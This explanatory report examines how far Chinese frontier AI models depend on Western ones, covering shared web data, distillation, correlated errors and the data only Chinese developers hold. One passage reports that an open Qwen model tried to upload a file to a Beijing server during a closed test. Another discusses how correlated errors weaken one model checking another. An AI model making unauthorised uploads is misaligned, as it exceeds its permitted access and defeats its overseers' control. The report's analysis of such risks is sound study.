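# How independent are Chinese frontier AI models from Western ones?

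## What would it mean for two families of models to be independent?

Frontier AI models are the most capable large language models. They write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer as agents. Most come from the United States, where the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or from China, where they are DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. The two groups answer to rival governments, and since 2022 US export controls have restricted the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy. Their models can still draw on the same sources, because a laboratory in Hangzhou can train on the same web pages as one in San Francisco, or on answers that an American model wrote.

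### How a model is made

Building a model takes more text than any company could write for itself. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages released in Singapore in late 2025, was built on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Developers gather most of their text from the public web, and Chinese and Western developers can both download much of it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Two models can therefore resemble each other simply because they learned from the same pages. The web also contains a good deal of text written by earlier models, so a developer can train on a rival's output without meaning to.

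Specialist firms sell training examples and "environments", simulated tasks on which a model can practise and earn a score. Florian Brand, talking to Nathan Lambert in *Open models recap* in July 2026, thought that Chinese laboratories had begun to buy more of this material, and that they might be getting the same data as Western laboratories, but later and at a discount. He had no figures and doubted that any would become public.

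In pretraining, the developer turns the text into a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to assign a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave probability *q* to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −log *q*, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Much of what the model learns is stored in the weights, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares to billions or trillions of dials. Developers call the pretrained model a base model.

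A model's weights normally start out random, but developers can also start from an existing model's weights. When Chinese companies rushed to compete with ChatGPT, many of them began with Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Methods spread even more easily than weights, because laboratories publish papers about them. On 20 November 2026 an American company, Thinking Machines Lab, presented Inkling 2 Mini, a model that runs its middle layers three times for each token. By 23 November Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which works on the same principle, was also available. Willison (2026) remarked on the coincidence in *GLM-5.4*. Neither company had time to copy the other's finished product, so presumably both had drawn on the same research.

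A base model continues text and makes a poor assistant until post-training turns it into a useful one. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can change a model a good deal without changing its pretraining. For example, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot used much more computing power for this stage and trained the model on tasks from hundreds of domains, and the score on the company's own test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

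One company's model can also influence another's during post-training, because people don't have to write the training examples. In distillation, a developer trains its model (the student) on the outputs of another model (the teacher). How far Chinese developers have done this with Western models is disputed. Another company's model can also act as a judge that scores the student's attempts. The student is then trained to produce answers that the judge scores highly, but not on text the judge wrote.

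At release, the developer either offers the model as a service on its own computers or publishes the weights. Customers of a service see only the model's outputs, but those are enough for distillation. If the weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can also run the model, retrain it and release the result under a new name, as happened when Alibaba's Qwen was used to make Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were built on Chinese models. Influence once ran mainly from Llama to China, but now it also runs from China to other countries. Text written by any of these models can also end up on the web and be collected to train later ones.

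Published weights do not come with a record of which earlier models contributed to them. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, stressed to Scientific American that "open weight" is not "open source". A developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and development history private. For most current models, outsiders know who the developer is but have to infer what went into the model.

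### The developers and their models

At the start of December 2026 the leading models were these.

| Developer | Country | Leading model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro; newer and smaller, V4.1-Flash | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed; smaller Qwen4 models to be open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 | Promised, after safety work |
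| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M4 | Promised within weeks |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 | Closed |

The field includes more than eight companies. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, among them Tencent and Baidu, and Western developers also include Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. The Chinese flagships are very large. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, or weights. Only 66 billion are active for any one token (a piece of text), because M4 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Even DeepSeek's smaller model, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

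The last column has been changing. For a while, Chinese models were mostly open and American ones mostly closed. Moonshot still fits this pattern, having put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Alibaba, however, kept Qwen4-Max closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). MiniMax launched M4 as a service first and plans to publish the weights some weeks later, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (*新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, 2026).

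DeepSeek has gone further and set written conditions for releasing model weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The conditions have three tiers, which apply separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a new model falls short of the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area, DeepSeek may publish it. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek must first carry out further analysis and mitigation and approve the release. If it is at the global frontier, DeepSeek needs documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. What DeepSeek may publish therefore depends partly on what its rivals have built, which is a small dependence of one group on the other.

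### Four senses of independence

Two models are independent in origin if different organisations made them, and the table shows whether this is so for any pair it lists. They are independent in inputs if they share no data, weights, methods or teacher model. Their errors are independent if one model's failure on a task does not change the probability that the other will fail on it. Their dispositions are independent if knowing one model's tendencies does not help predict the other's. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as flattering the user or cutting corners when a task turns out to be hard, that holds across situations, including ones the developer did not train for.

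Models from different countries can still share inputs. The early Chinese models that started from Llama were built by Chinese developers on American weights, and Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 is a Singaporean release built on Chinese weights. Even models with no shared inputs can make the same errors. If a false belief is common in both English and Chinese writing, two models can learn it from entirely different documents. Models can also get the same question wrong because it is hard or badly worded.

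Sharing inputs also doesn't guarantee that two models will make the same errors, though it is a reason to expect it. Models that share most of their pretraining text may still err differently if their developers post-trained them differently. Models can behave alike without making the same errors. Two models might get different history questions wrong and yet both tell users what they want to hear. This could happen without any copying, perhaps because both developers rewarded answers that human raters liked.

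### Why it matters whether models fail together

Companies often want a second model as a checker or a fallback. They might have one model write software and another review it, or keep a second model ready in case the first proves unsafe. For some purposes, the second model only needs to come from a different company. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Customers it turned away could have gone to any other supplier, however similar its model. The same would be true if a law banned one company. But a second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones.

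A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let each of two models fail on a task with probability *p*. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success; each model's result then has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *r* between the two results is their covariance divided by that variance, and the covariance is the probability that both fail minus *p*². Rearranging gives

joint failure = *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*).

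If *p* = 0.05, each model fails on one task in twenty. With no correlation, both fail on 0.25% of tasks. With *r* = 0.5, the share is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%, which is about ten times as high. Of the tasks the first model gets wrong, the second model, as reviewer, gets 5% wrong with no correlation and 52.5% wrong with *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 it gets all of them wrong, so it adds nothing as a reviewer.

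Even a small correlation can make joint failures much more common. At *p* = 0.05, a correlation of just over 0.05 doubles their rate compared with independent models. For a given correlation, this relative increase grows as models improve. If each model fails only once in a hundred tasks and *r* stays at 0.5, they fail together about fifty times as often as independent models would. Both models are far safer than before, but adding the second improves safety much less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

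A high *r* between a Chinese and a Western model is weak evidence of shared lineage until someone has allowed for question difficulty or compared the pair with other pairs on the same questions. Suppose two models with no common ancestry take a test. Neither ever fails the easiest 90% of the questions, and each fails the remaining 10% half the time, independently of the other. Each model's overall failure rate is 5%, and both fail on 2.5% of the questions, giving a correlation of about 0.47 that comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions. The correlation still matters for safety, because it makes the second model a less reliable checker of the first, whatever the cause.

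It also matters how the models are wrong. If two models give different wrong answers to a question, anyone comparing them can see that at least one is wrong, but the same wrong answer from both looks like confirmation. A model reviewing another model's work can also miss an error without sharing the false belief behind it, if it tends to approve work that looks confident.

### Telling a disposition from surface compliance

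The last of the four senses is the hardest to judge, because Chinese and Western models visibly differ in what they will say about politics, and people can easily mistake this for a difference in character. Suppose a Chinese model declines to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 but describes them accurately when asked indirectly, and behaves much like its Western counterparts in coding, medical advice and negotiation. Its refusal is surface compliance, meaning that its developer has made it follow a rule on one topic without changing its knowledge or general tendencies.

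A model might side with whoever holds authority, both when it gives advice about a quarrel at work and when, acting as an agent in a company's accounts, it finds that a manager has been stealing. If Chinese models did this reliably and Western ones did not, the two families would differ in disposition, because no rule about political speech covers the company's accounts.

The main test is therefore whether the difference appears in situations far from any rule or training example that could explain it directly. It should also persist when the tester rewords the question, changes the language or removes the developer's outer filters. Testers can remove those filters if the model's weights are open, because they can run it outside the company's service. According to TechNode, DeepSeek's own framework requires testing open-weight candidates without service-level safeguards, because other people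 could run them that way. A model's actions when using tools should count for more than its answers to a questionnaire about values. If a little retraining restores the missing answers and changes nothing else, the restriction was probably shallow, although retraining can also remove a genuine disposition.

Claude and GPT differ from each other, and so do successive versions of Kimi. Differences between Chinese and Western models therefore support the idea of two distinct kinds only if they are larger than the differences within each group.

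Some findings will fit neither description. According to Stan, Alibaba said publicly that it had removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's skill at cyberattacks. If that worked, the model is less able to attack, but this difference in capability doesn't show what it would do if it could. Single incidents are also hard to classify. Stan reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere caught an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment. That is alarming, but before calling it a disposition, we would want to see it recur across different tasks and know how often Western models attempt unauthorised uploads under the same conditions. A narrow rule may also spread. A model that has learned to dodge one set of political questions could become evasive in general, which would count as a disposition whatever its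 developer had intended.

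## What text do Chinese and Western models both learn from?

Chinese and Western developers take much of their pretraining text from the same public sources, chiefly Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub, Wikipedia and archives of scientific papers. The technical reports that companies publish with new models show this, but they don't contain enough detail to work out how much of the text is the same. The reports have also become less informative as the models have improved.

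### What the developers disclose

The table covers some of the better-documented models (T stands for trillion tokens).

| Model | Year | Pretraining data | What the developer disclosed about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 2024 | 2T | English and Chinese; Common Crawl named as a source |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8T | More mathematics, code and languages than before; no named sources |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Over 32T | Broad categories |
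| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18T, up from 7T | Kinds of text favoured or cut back |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36T | 119 languages and dialects, without shares; some text written by Qwen models |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5T | Four broad domains |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | About 15T more, text and images | The same four domains for text |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 15.6T | Shares by type of text |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 30T | Shares by type of source |

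Moonshot discloses little about the text its Kimi models learn from. *Kimi K2* (2025) divides the model's 15.5 trillion training tokens into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, but names no source archive or dataset and gives no language shares. For most of the processing, it refers readers to the report on the older Kimi K1.5, which listed English and Chinese as separate domains. Moonshot then trained a nearly finished K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), and described them using the same four categories. It published Kimi K3's weights and code but, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, described how it collected the training data without releasing it. Moonshot has a commercial reason to withhold details, since *Kimi K3* (2026) credits better "training and data recipes", together with a new design, with making training about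 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

DeepSeek also discloses less about its training text than it used to. Its 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2 gave a language ratio of about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones, but the V3 report has no such figure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes building on V3's data, enlarging the multilingual part and favouring long documents such as scientific papers, but it gives no language shares and names no archive.

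OpenAI did not disclose how it built GPT-4's dataset when it launched the model in 2023. Meta was more open about Llama 3, which trained on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Microsoft has recently been more open still. Its MAI-Thinking-1 model trained on 54.6% code and only 14.9% ordinary web text, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of Microsoft's report by the blogger finisky. The share of code therefore differs by a factor of three between two American companies' models, so a difference between a Chinese model's mix and a Western one's would not by itself be strong evidence that nationality was the reason.

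### How a web page becomes training text

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, releases its archive in snapshots of billions of web pages each. Most of a snapshot is useless for training. A developer has to extract the text from the page code, sort it by language, remove duplicates and decide which of the remaining pages are good enough to use. Two developers who start with the same snapshot can end up with different text at each stage.

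Developers first have to extract the text from each web page, which is mostly layout instructions, menus and advertising. Many standard tools keep the plain paragraphs but lose formulas, code blocks and tables, so one developer's copy of a physics page may contain the equations and another's may not. Microsoft wrote special extractors for some sites. For Wikipedia, it trained on the raw markup instead of extracted text, even though the markup is about three times as long, because existing tools often corrupt the fact boxes at the side of an article.

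Next, a small classifier estimates which language each page is in, and the developer sets the minimum score for keeping a page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb, an open collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, and kept only pages that their classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English. A developer that also wants Chinese text keeps pages that this rule discards.

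The web is full of copies. Exact ones are easy to find, but near-copies need a measure of similarity. Software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, so that two documents become two sets, *A* and *B*, and their similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of runs found in both, divided by the number found in either. Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of pages. The usual shortcut, MinHash, assigns each run of words a random number and records the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *J*, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers gives a good estimate. Microsoft treats documents as near-copies at a threshold of 0.8. It also removes pages that merely mean the same thing, such as the hundredth solution to a standard programming exercise, and it finds these with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B,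 a small model from Alibaba. A Chinese model thus helped to decide what an American one would read.

DeepSeek searched for duplicate pages more widely than Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb. For DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek compared pages across 91 snapshots and removed 89.8% of the documents, whereas the same method removed 22.2% within a single snapshot. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, because removing them across all snapshots had produced worse models. A page that stayed online for years could therefore appear many times in FineWeb but only once in DeepSeek's corpus, and a model learns more from text that is repeated in its training data.

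### DeepSeekMath's search for mathematics

The best-documented example of selecting good pages is DeepSeekMath, a small model for mathematics that Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek described in 2024. They wanted to collect all the mathematics in Common Crawl, which contained about 40 billion pages after they removed duplicates.

They started from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that researchers at Western universities had picked out of Common Crawl. They took 500,000 of its pages as positive examples and 500,000 random web pages as negative ones, and trained a classifier called fastText to tell them apart. FastText is crude but very fast. It averages learned vectors for a page's words and short phrases, then turns the average into a score. The team ran it over all of Common Crawl, ranked the pages by score and kept the top 40 billion tokens.

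A classifier trained on one collection mostly finds pages like those in the collection. To find other kinds of pages, the team grouped the archive by website and looked for sites where the classifier had picked more than 10% of the pages, such as MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. People then marked which sections of these sites were mathematical. The team added the pages the classifier had missed in those sections to its positive examples, retrained the classifier and searched again. Nearly 98% of the material found in the fourth round had already been found in the third, so the team stopped with 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens, mainly in English and Chinese. It also deleted passages that shared a run of ten words with common mathematics tests, so that the model could not score well by having seen the answers.

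The DeepSeekMath corpus was about nine times the size of OpenWebMath, so it was hardly a copy. But DeepSeek's first examples of mathematical pages came from OpenWebMath, a Western selection from the same archive, Common Crawl.

Different classifiers can select very different text. Su, Kong and colleagues at the American chip company NVIDIA ran two well-known quality classifiers over the same Common Crawl pages when they built their open collection, Nemotron-CC (2024). Of the documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only about 10% got that rating from both. Both classifiers were Western, and the figure covers only the top-rated pages. The choice of classifier would matter much less to a developer that keeps most of the archive. Chinese developers must also remove material that Chinese law forbids.

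### Rewriting

Many developers now add a last stage in which a language model rewrites the remaining pages. Moonshot did this with factual and mathematical text for Kimi K2. Its software splits a long document into pieces, has a model rephrase each one in a new style with the preceding text in view, joins the pieces and checks the meaning against the original. In a test, an early version of K2 scored 23.76% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after training on the original text ten times, and 28.94% after training once on each of ten different rephrasings. Moonshot also translated mathematical material from other languages into English.

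Rewriting now happens on a large scale. For Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI, the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The choice of rewriting model affects the result. A Japanese team, worried about the licence on text written by Meta's Llama, rebuilt a mathematics collection using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to select and rewrite the text. The new collection has more documents than the original but fewer tokens, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The team also used every Common Crawl snapshot available through 2025, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

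Rewriting makes overlap harder to define. If Moonshot and Arcee each rewrite the same encyclopaedia article, a search for matching text may find almost no overlap between the two versions. Their models would still learn the same information, including any errors in the article.

### Code, papers, books and ready-made collections

The DeepSeekMath paper also gives a full breakdown of the model's training data, which is unusual. A Western laboratory could have downloaded the raw material for nearly all of it. Of the 500 billion tokens in the training run, 56% came from the new mathematics corpus, 20% from GitHub, 10% from the paper archive arXiv, 10% from general English and Chinese web text, and 4% from AlgebraicStack, an open collection of mathematical code.

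GitHub is probably the most important of these shared sources today, because AI developers have turned to coding agents. Moonshot gave code more weight in Kimi K2.5's training data and added whole repositories with their bug reports, code reviews and change histories. The code in Microsoft's training data also came from public GitHub repositories. Programmers in China and the United States work on many of the same projects there and mostly write the documentation in English.

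The sources of books are less clear, but both sides have used at least one in common, Anna's Archive, a site that offers pirated books. DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek-VL, a model that reads images, mentions about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from the site. Court records in the American copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta* show that Meta also downloaded books through it.

Developers can also use text that someone else has already filtered. In its *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou cites the FineWeb paper for web text and the Nemotron-CC paper for filtered Common Crawl snapshots. This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer training on a Western selection of the web, although Kuaishou is not one of the leading laboratories. One collection can supply most of a model's training text. NVIDIA's Nemotron releases account for about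 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the Korean-oriented model *Motif 3* (2026).

Chinese models also influence Western collections of training text. NVIDIA used a Qwen3 model to rephrase web pages for the second version of Nemotron-CC, so models trained on that version learn partly from a Chinese model's wording. *AutoMathText V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) describes an open collection drawn from more than 50 sources. A classifier based on Qwen2 scores the quality of 2.46 trillion tokens in the collection, so developers who use it rely on a Chinese model's scores.

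Microsoft, by contrast, used no open training datasets for MAI-Thinking-1. It used its own crawler and blocked Hugging Face and its mirrors entirely. Its model and Kuaishou's may still have been trained on many of the same pages, since both companies collected text from the public web.

### Text that earlier models wrote

The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on a sample of 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and found that by late 2024, AI was writing more new articles than people were. A second count in May 2026, which *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also cites, found roughly equal numbers. Detectors make mistakes, and the count gives an unread junk page the same weight as a newspaper story, so the share of AI text in a well-filtered corpus may be much lower.

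DeepSeek has acknowledged that such text got into its own data. In their 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues wrote that the base model was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The company has an interest in this account, since critics accuse it of copying OpenAI on purpose. But models do learn from other models' text in this way, which is one innocent explanation when a Chinese model introduces itself as ChatGPT. Western models can likewise learn from Chinese ones, now that people all over the world publish text from Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek.

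Developers filter some AI-written text out of their training data. For V4, DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages to guard against model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on other models' output. That filter would probably miss a good answer that someone got from Claude and posted on a forum under their own name. Microsoft tried to detect and remove all AI-written text, but the passages that read most like human writing are hard to detect.

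A model can be pretrained on chatbot text without talking like a chatbot by default. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public. Its pretraining text included chatbots' stock statement that they are AI language models and don't have feelings or the like. After four trillion tokens, the base model still gave such a sentence a probability close to zero. Post-training on 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations then multiplied that probability by about 200. The base model could play a chatbot when a story called for one, so it had learned the style but didn't use it by default. A larger model might behave differently, and the test was narrow, since a model could absorb false facts or habits of reasoning from AI-written pages without ever repeating the stock phrase. Still, chatbot text that ends up in pretraining data by accident seems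 to be a weak way to pass on a chatbot's character.

### Estimating the overlap

No leading developer publishes its corpus, so outside researchers have not measured how much text frontier Chinese and Western models share, and they make educated guesses instead. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a study of a model's internal activity, describes the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as undisclosed and says it "plausibly contains every source" tested in the study, including FineWeb-2 (a multilingual successor to FineWeb), the code collection The Stack, OpenWebMath and arXiv papers.

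Two developers who choose training text from the same pool must share some of it if their selections add up to more than the pool. If the pool holds *U* distinct tokens and they keep *a* and *b* of them, they share at least *a* + *b* − *U*. Microsoft had about 8.1 trillion distinct tokens of web text and trained on 4.5 trillion. If a second developer picked 4.5 trillion from the same pool, the two would share at least 0.9 trillion, or 20% of what each used. If both picked at random, they would share about 2.5 trillion, or 56%. Similar quality filters would raise that figure, and separate crawls would lower it.

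Good mathematical text is far scarcer. Microsoft found only about 0.3 trillion distinct tokens of it and trained on them more than five times on average. A second developer with the same pool would presumably also use nearly all of it, so the two would train on almost the same mathematical text, and repetition would increase that text's influence. The same reasoning applies to well-known scientific papers and Wikipedia, so the overlap is probably greatest in technical and reference material and smaller in general web pages.

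Chinese and Western models probably share the least text outside English. Microsoft had 8.1 trillion distinct tokens in its multilingual pool but used only half a trillion of them, or 1.6% of its training text. DeepSeek-V2's corpus contained more Chinese than English.

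## What data do Chinese developers have that Western ones lack?

Western developers can download Chinese text from the open web about as easily as Chinese developers can, so those that train on little of it do so mostly by choice. Chinese developers can have exclusive access only to text that never reaches the open web, such as posts inside apps, or to datasets that Chinese institutions share within China.

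### How much Chinese the open web offers

Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl. Table.Media's *AI* (2024) gives 5.2%, against 43.2% for English, and Wang and Zhi (2024), in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*, give 4.8%. Estimates for the web as a whole vary far more, evidently depending on which sites they count. The tracker W3Techs puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content and English at nearly half, according to The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). OBDILCI's *WWW state of multilingualism* puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages, almost level with English, but at only 2.8% on the million most visited sites.

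Even at 5% of Common Crawl, Chinese would account for about 2 billion of the 40 billion pages that DeepSeek searched for mathematics. Chinese researchers complain more about quality than quantity. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, quotes Tang and adds that censors constantly delete Chinese web pages.

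Crawlers also can't reach much everyday Chinese writing. They collect pages by following links, and they generally can't enter apps that require a login. Chinese people read and publish much of their writing inside such apps, above all Tencent's WeChat and ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The Next Web reports that neither shares its data with outside developers, so AI laboratories have to use poorer sources.

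Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, nevertheless said in August 2025 that most domestic models trained on data that was more than 60% Chinese, and some on as much as 80%, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). That can't be true of all the leading models. DeepSeek-V2's corpus held only 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones, so Chinese made up at most 1.12/2.12 of it, or about 53%. Its successors used a broader mix, which probably lowered that share. *ChuXin* (2024), the report on a small open model, lists a training weight of 11% for Chinese data, although the developers had gathered 580 billion tokens of it. RefinedWeb, an English web collection with fewer tokens, got 29%. Liu may have been counting the many specialised models that Chinese companies build for domestic use.

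### The public collections

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute, released one of the first large Chinese collections, WuDao, in 2021. It held about 3 terabytes of text, mostly from web pages, and BAAI published 200 gigabytes of it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published WanJuan in 2023. It combines Chinese and English text with images and video, and totals more than 2 terabytes.

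The later flagship series from BAAI, a Chinese state institute, is called CCI, for Chinese Corpora Internet. BAAI selected 500 gigabytes of high-quality text from the third version by having Alibaba's Qwen2-72B score sample pages and training a small classifier to imitate the scores. The fourth version, from 2025, is about 35 terabytes. Most of it, 22.5 terabytes, is English web text that the American company NVIDIA selected for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and only 5.2 terabytes are Chinese web text.

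Chinese developers have also borrowed Western methods. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls the scarcity of high-quality Chinese datasets a significant challenge and offers, among other things, Fineweb-edu-chinese. This dataset is modeled on FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational value.

Some smaller developers name the collections they used. *Memory³* (2024), a paper on an experimental language model, lists WanJuan, Wenshu and MNBVC as its main Chinese sources. Together these held 500 terabytes before filtering, compared with 200 terabytes of English, though raw volume is a poor guide to how much usable text remained. ChuXin's developers took part of their Chinese text from multilingual collections that Western researchers had built from web crawls. They filtered it with rules and with a language model that flagged improbable text. Western developers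 can also use most of these collections.

Western developers can also get Chinese state propaganda. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* examines CulturaX, an open collection with 189.5 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared five-word sequences in each document with those in two sets of state material: newspaper articles printed from an official script, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. They counted a document as a match if the similarity reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, while Chinese Wikipedia supplied only about 0.04% of the collection. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenary meetings, the match rate reached 24%. The researchers could not check commercial corpora, but a Western developer that trains on ordinary Chinese web text will take in a good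 deal of official writing unless it filters that material out.

### What the state is building

The state's own datasets have grown very quickly. In June 2025, China had about 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totaling 400 petabytes. A year later it had about 120,000, totaling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Very little of this can be text for chatbots. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which would fill about 0.14 petabytes at roughly four bytes per token, so the state's datasets are some ten thousand times larger. Video, images and machine readings presumably make up most of the volume.

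The government's plans are consistent with this. The April 2026 draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026) calls for datasets in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare, public security and robotics by the end of 2028. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026) lists datasets that developers want, and the items near the top include first-person video of hands handling objects, 3D design files and sensor readings from robot grippers. A Western laboratory would have trouble getting such data from Chinese factories, but the data matters more for robots and industrial software than for a general language model.

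The programme is also political. In *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考*, Li (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences library, argued that the training corpus largely determines a model's political stance, and that the state should lead the building of a corpus with the correct political direction. Official standards have since moved towards this by listing a "correct" viewpoint as one of five dimensions of dataset quality, alongside scale, security, results and breadth of use (Hoffman 2026, *Databases Centralized for AI Development*).

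Companies can also buy data on state-supervised exchanges, but they haven't bought much. TechNode put cumulative data trading, spurred by demand from AI training, at nearly 4 billion yuan ($552 million) by mid-2025, with nearly 80% of it through the Beijing exchange. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, a study of what holds back the supply of training data, Lin (2025) blames cumbersome checks before each listing. Some exchanges also require sellers to store their data with the exchange in advance, which makes companies nervous. Chinese law also obliges exchanges to hand data to the security services on demand, which gives companies another reason for caution.

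### Who holds the platform data

The large platforms have text that outsiders can't easily copy. Outside access differs a good deal between them.

| Company | Main platforms | What outside developers can get |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | WeChat | The company does not share it |
| ByteDance | Douyin | The company does not share it |
| Alibaba and its affiliate Ant | Taobao, Alipay | Law restricts the sharing of Alipay's data |
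| Baidu | Search, encyclopaedia, forums | Some public pages; about 0.1% of CulturaX's Chinese documents |
| Zhihu | Questions and answers | At least some answers, in a public dataset |
| Xiaohongshu | Lifestyle posts and reviews | Unclear |

Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, is the best-documented case. *C-ReD* (2026), a test for detecting AI-written Chinese, uses 2,956 user answers from Zhihu-KOL, a public dataset drawn from the site. A Western developer could download the same dataset.

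There is little direct evidence of whether the platform companies train their models on their users' posts. Tencent has an obvious motive to use WeChat's public articles, and ByteDance has one to use Douyin's captions and comments, but that doesn't mean they do. Alibaba's reports on Qwen mention languages and kinds of text without naming Taobao or any other Alibaba service as a source. Using private messages would carry much greater legal risk than using public posts.

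Chinese law makes even ordinary data collection uncertain. Lin says that under the Copyright Law a developer must get permission before training on a protected work. The law lists 13 kinds of fair use, and none clearly covers AI training. Using personal data also requires informed consent, and small companies struggle to meet the standard for anonymising it. Lin adds that companies will still produce and trade data of doubtful legality when the profit is clear, so developers may have more data than they would if everyone followed the rules. The April draft of the government's plan for sectoral AI datasets proposed widening fair use, but the final version was less ambitious, according to Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026).

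Commercial rivalry has restricted access further. When the search company Metaso indexed papers from CNKI, China's main academic database, CNKI accused it of infringing copyright. Metaso replied that it had used only bibliographic entries and abstracts, but stopped including CNKI's material. More recently, Huaxia Publishing House published a new translation with a printed ban on AI training. These restrictions keep text from Chinese developers as well as foreign ones.

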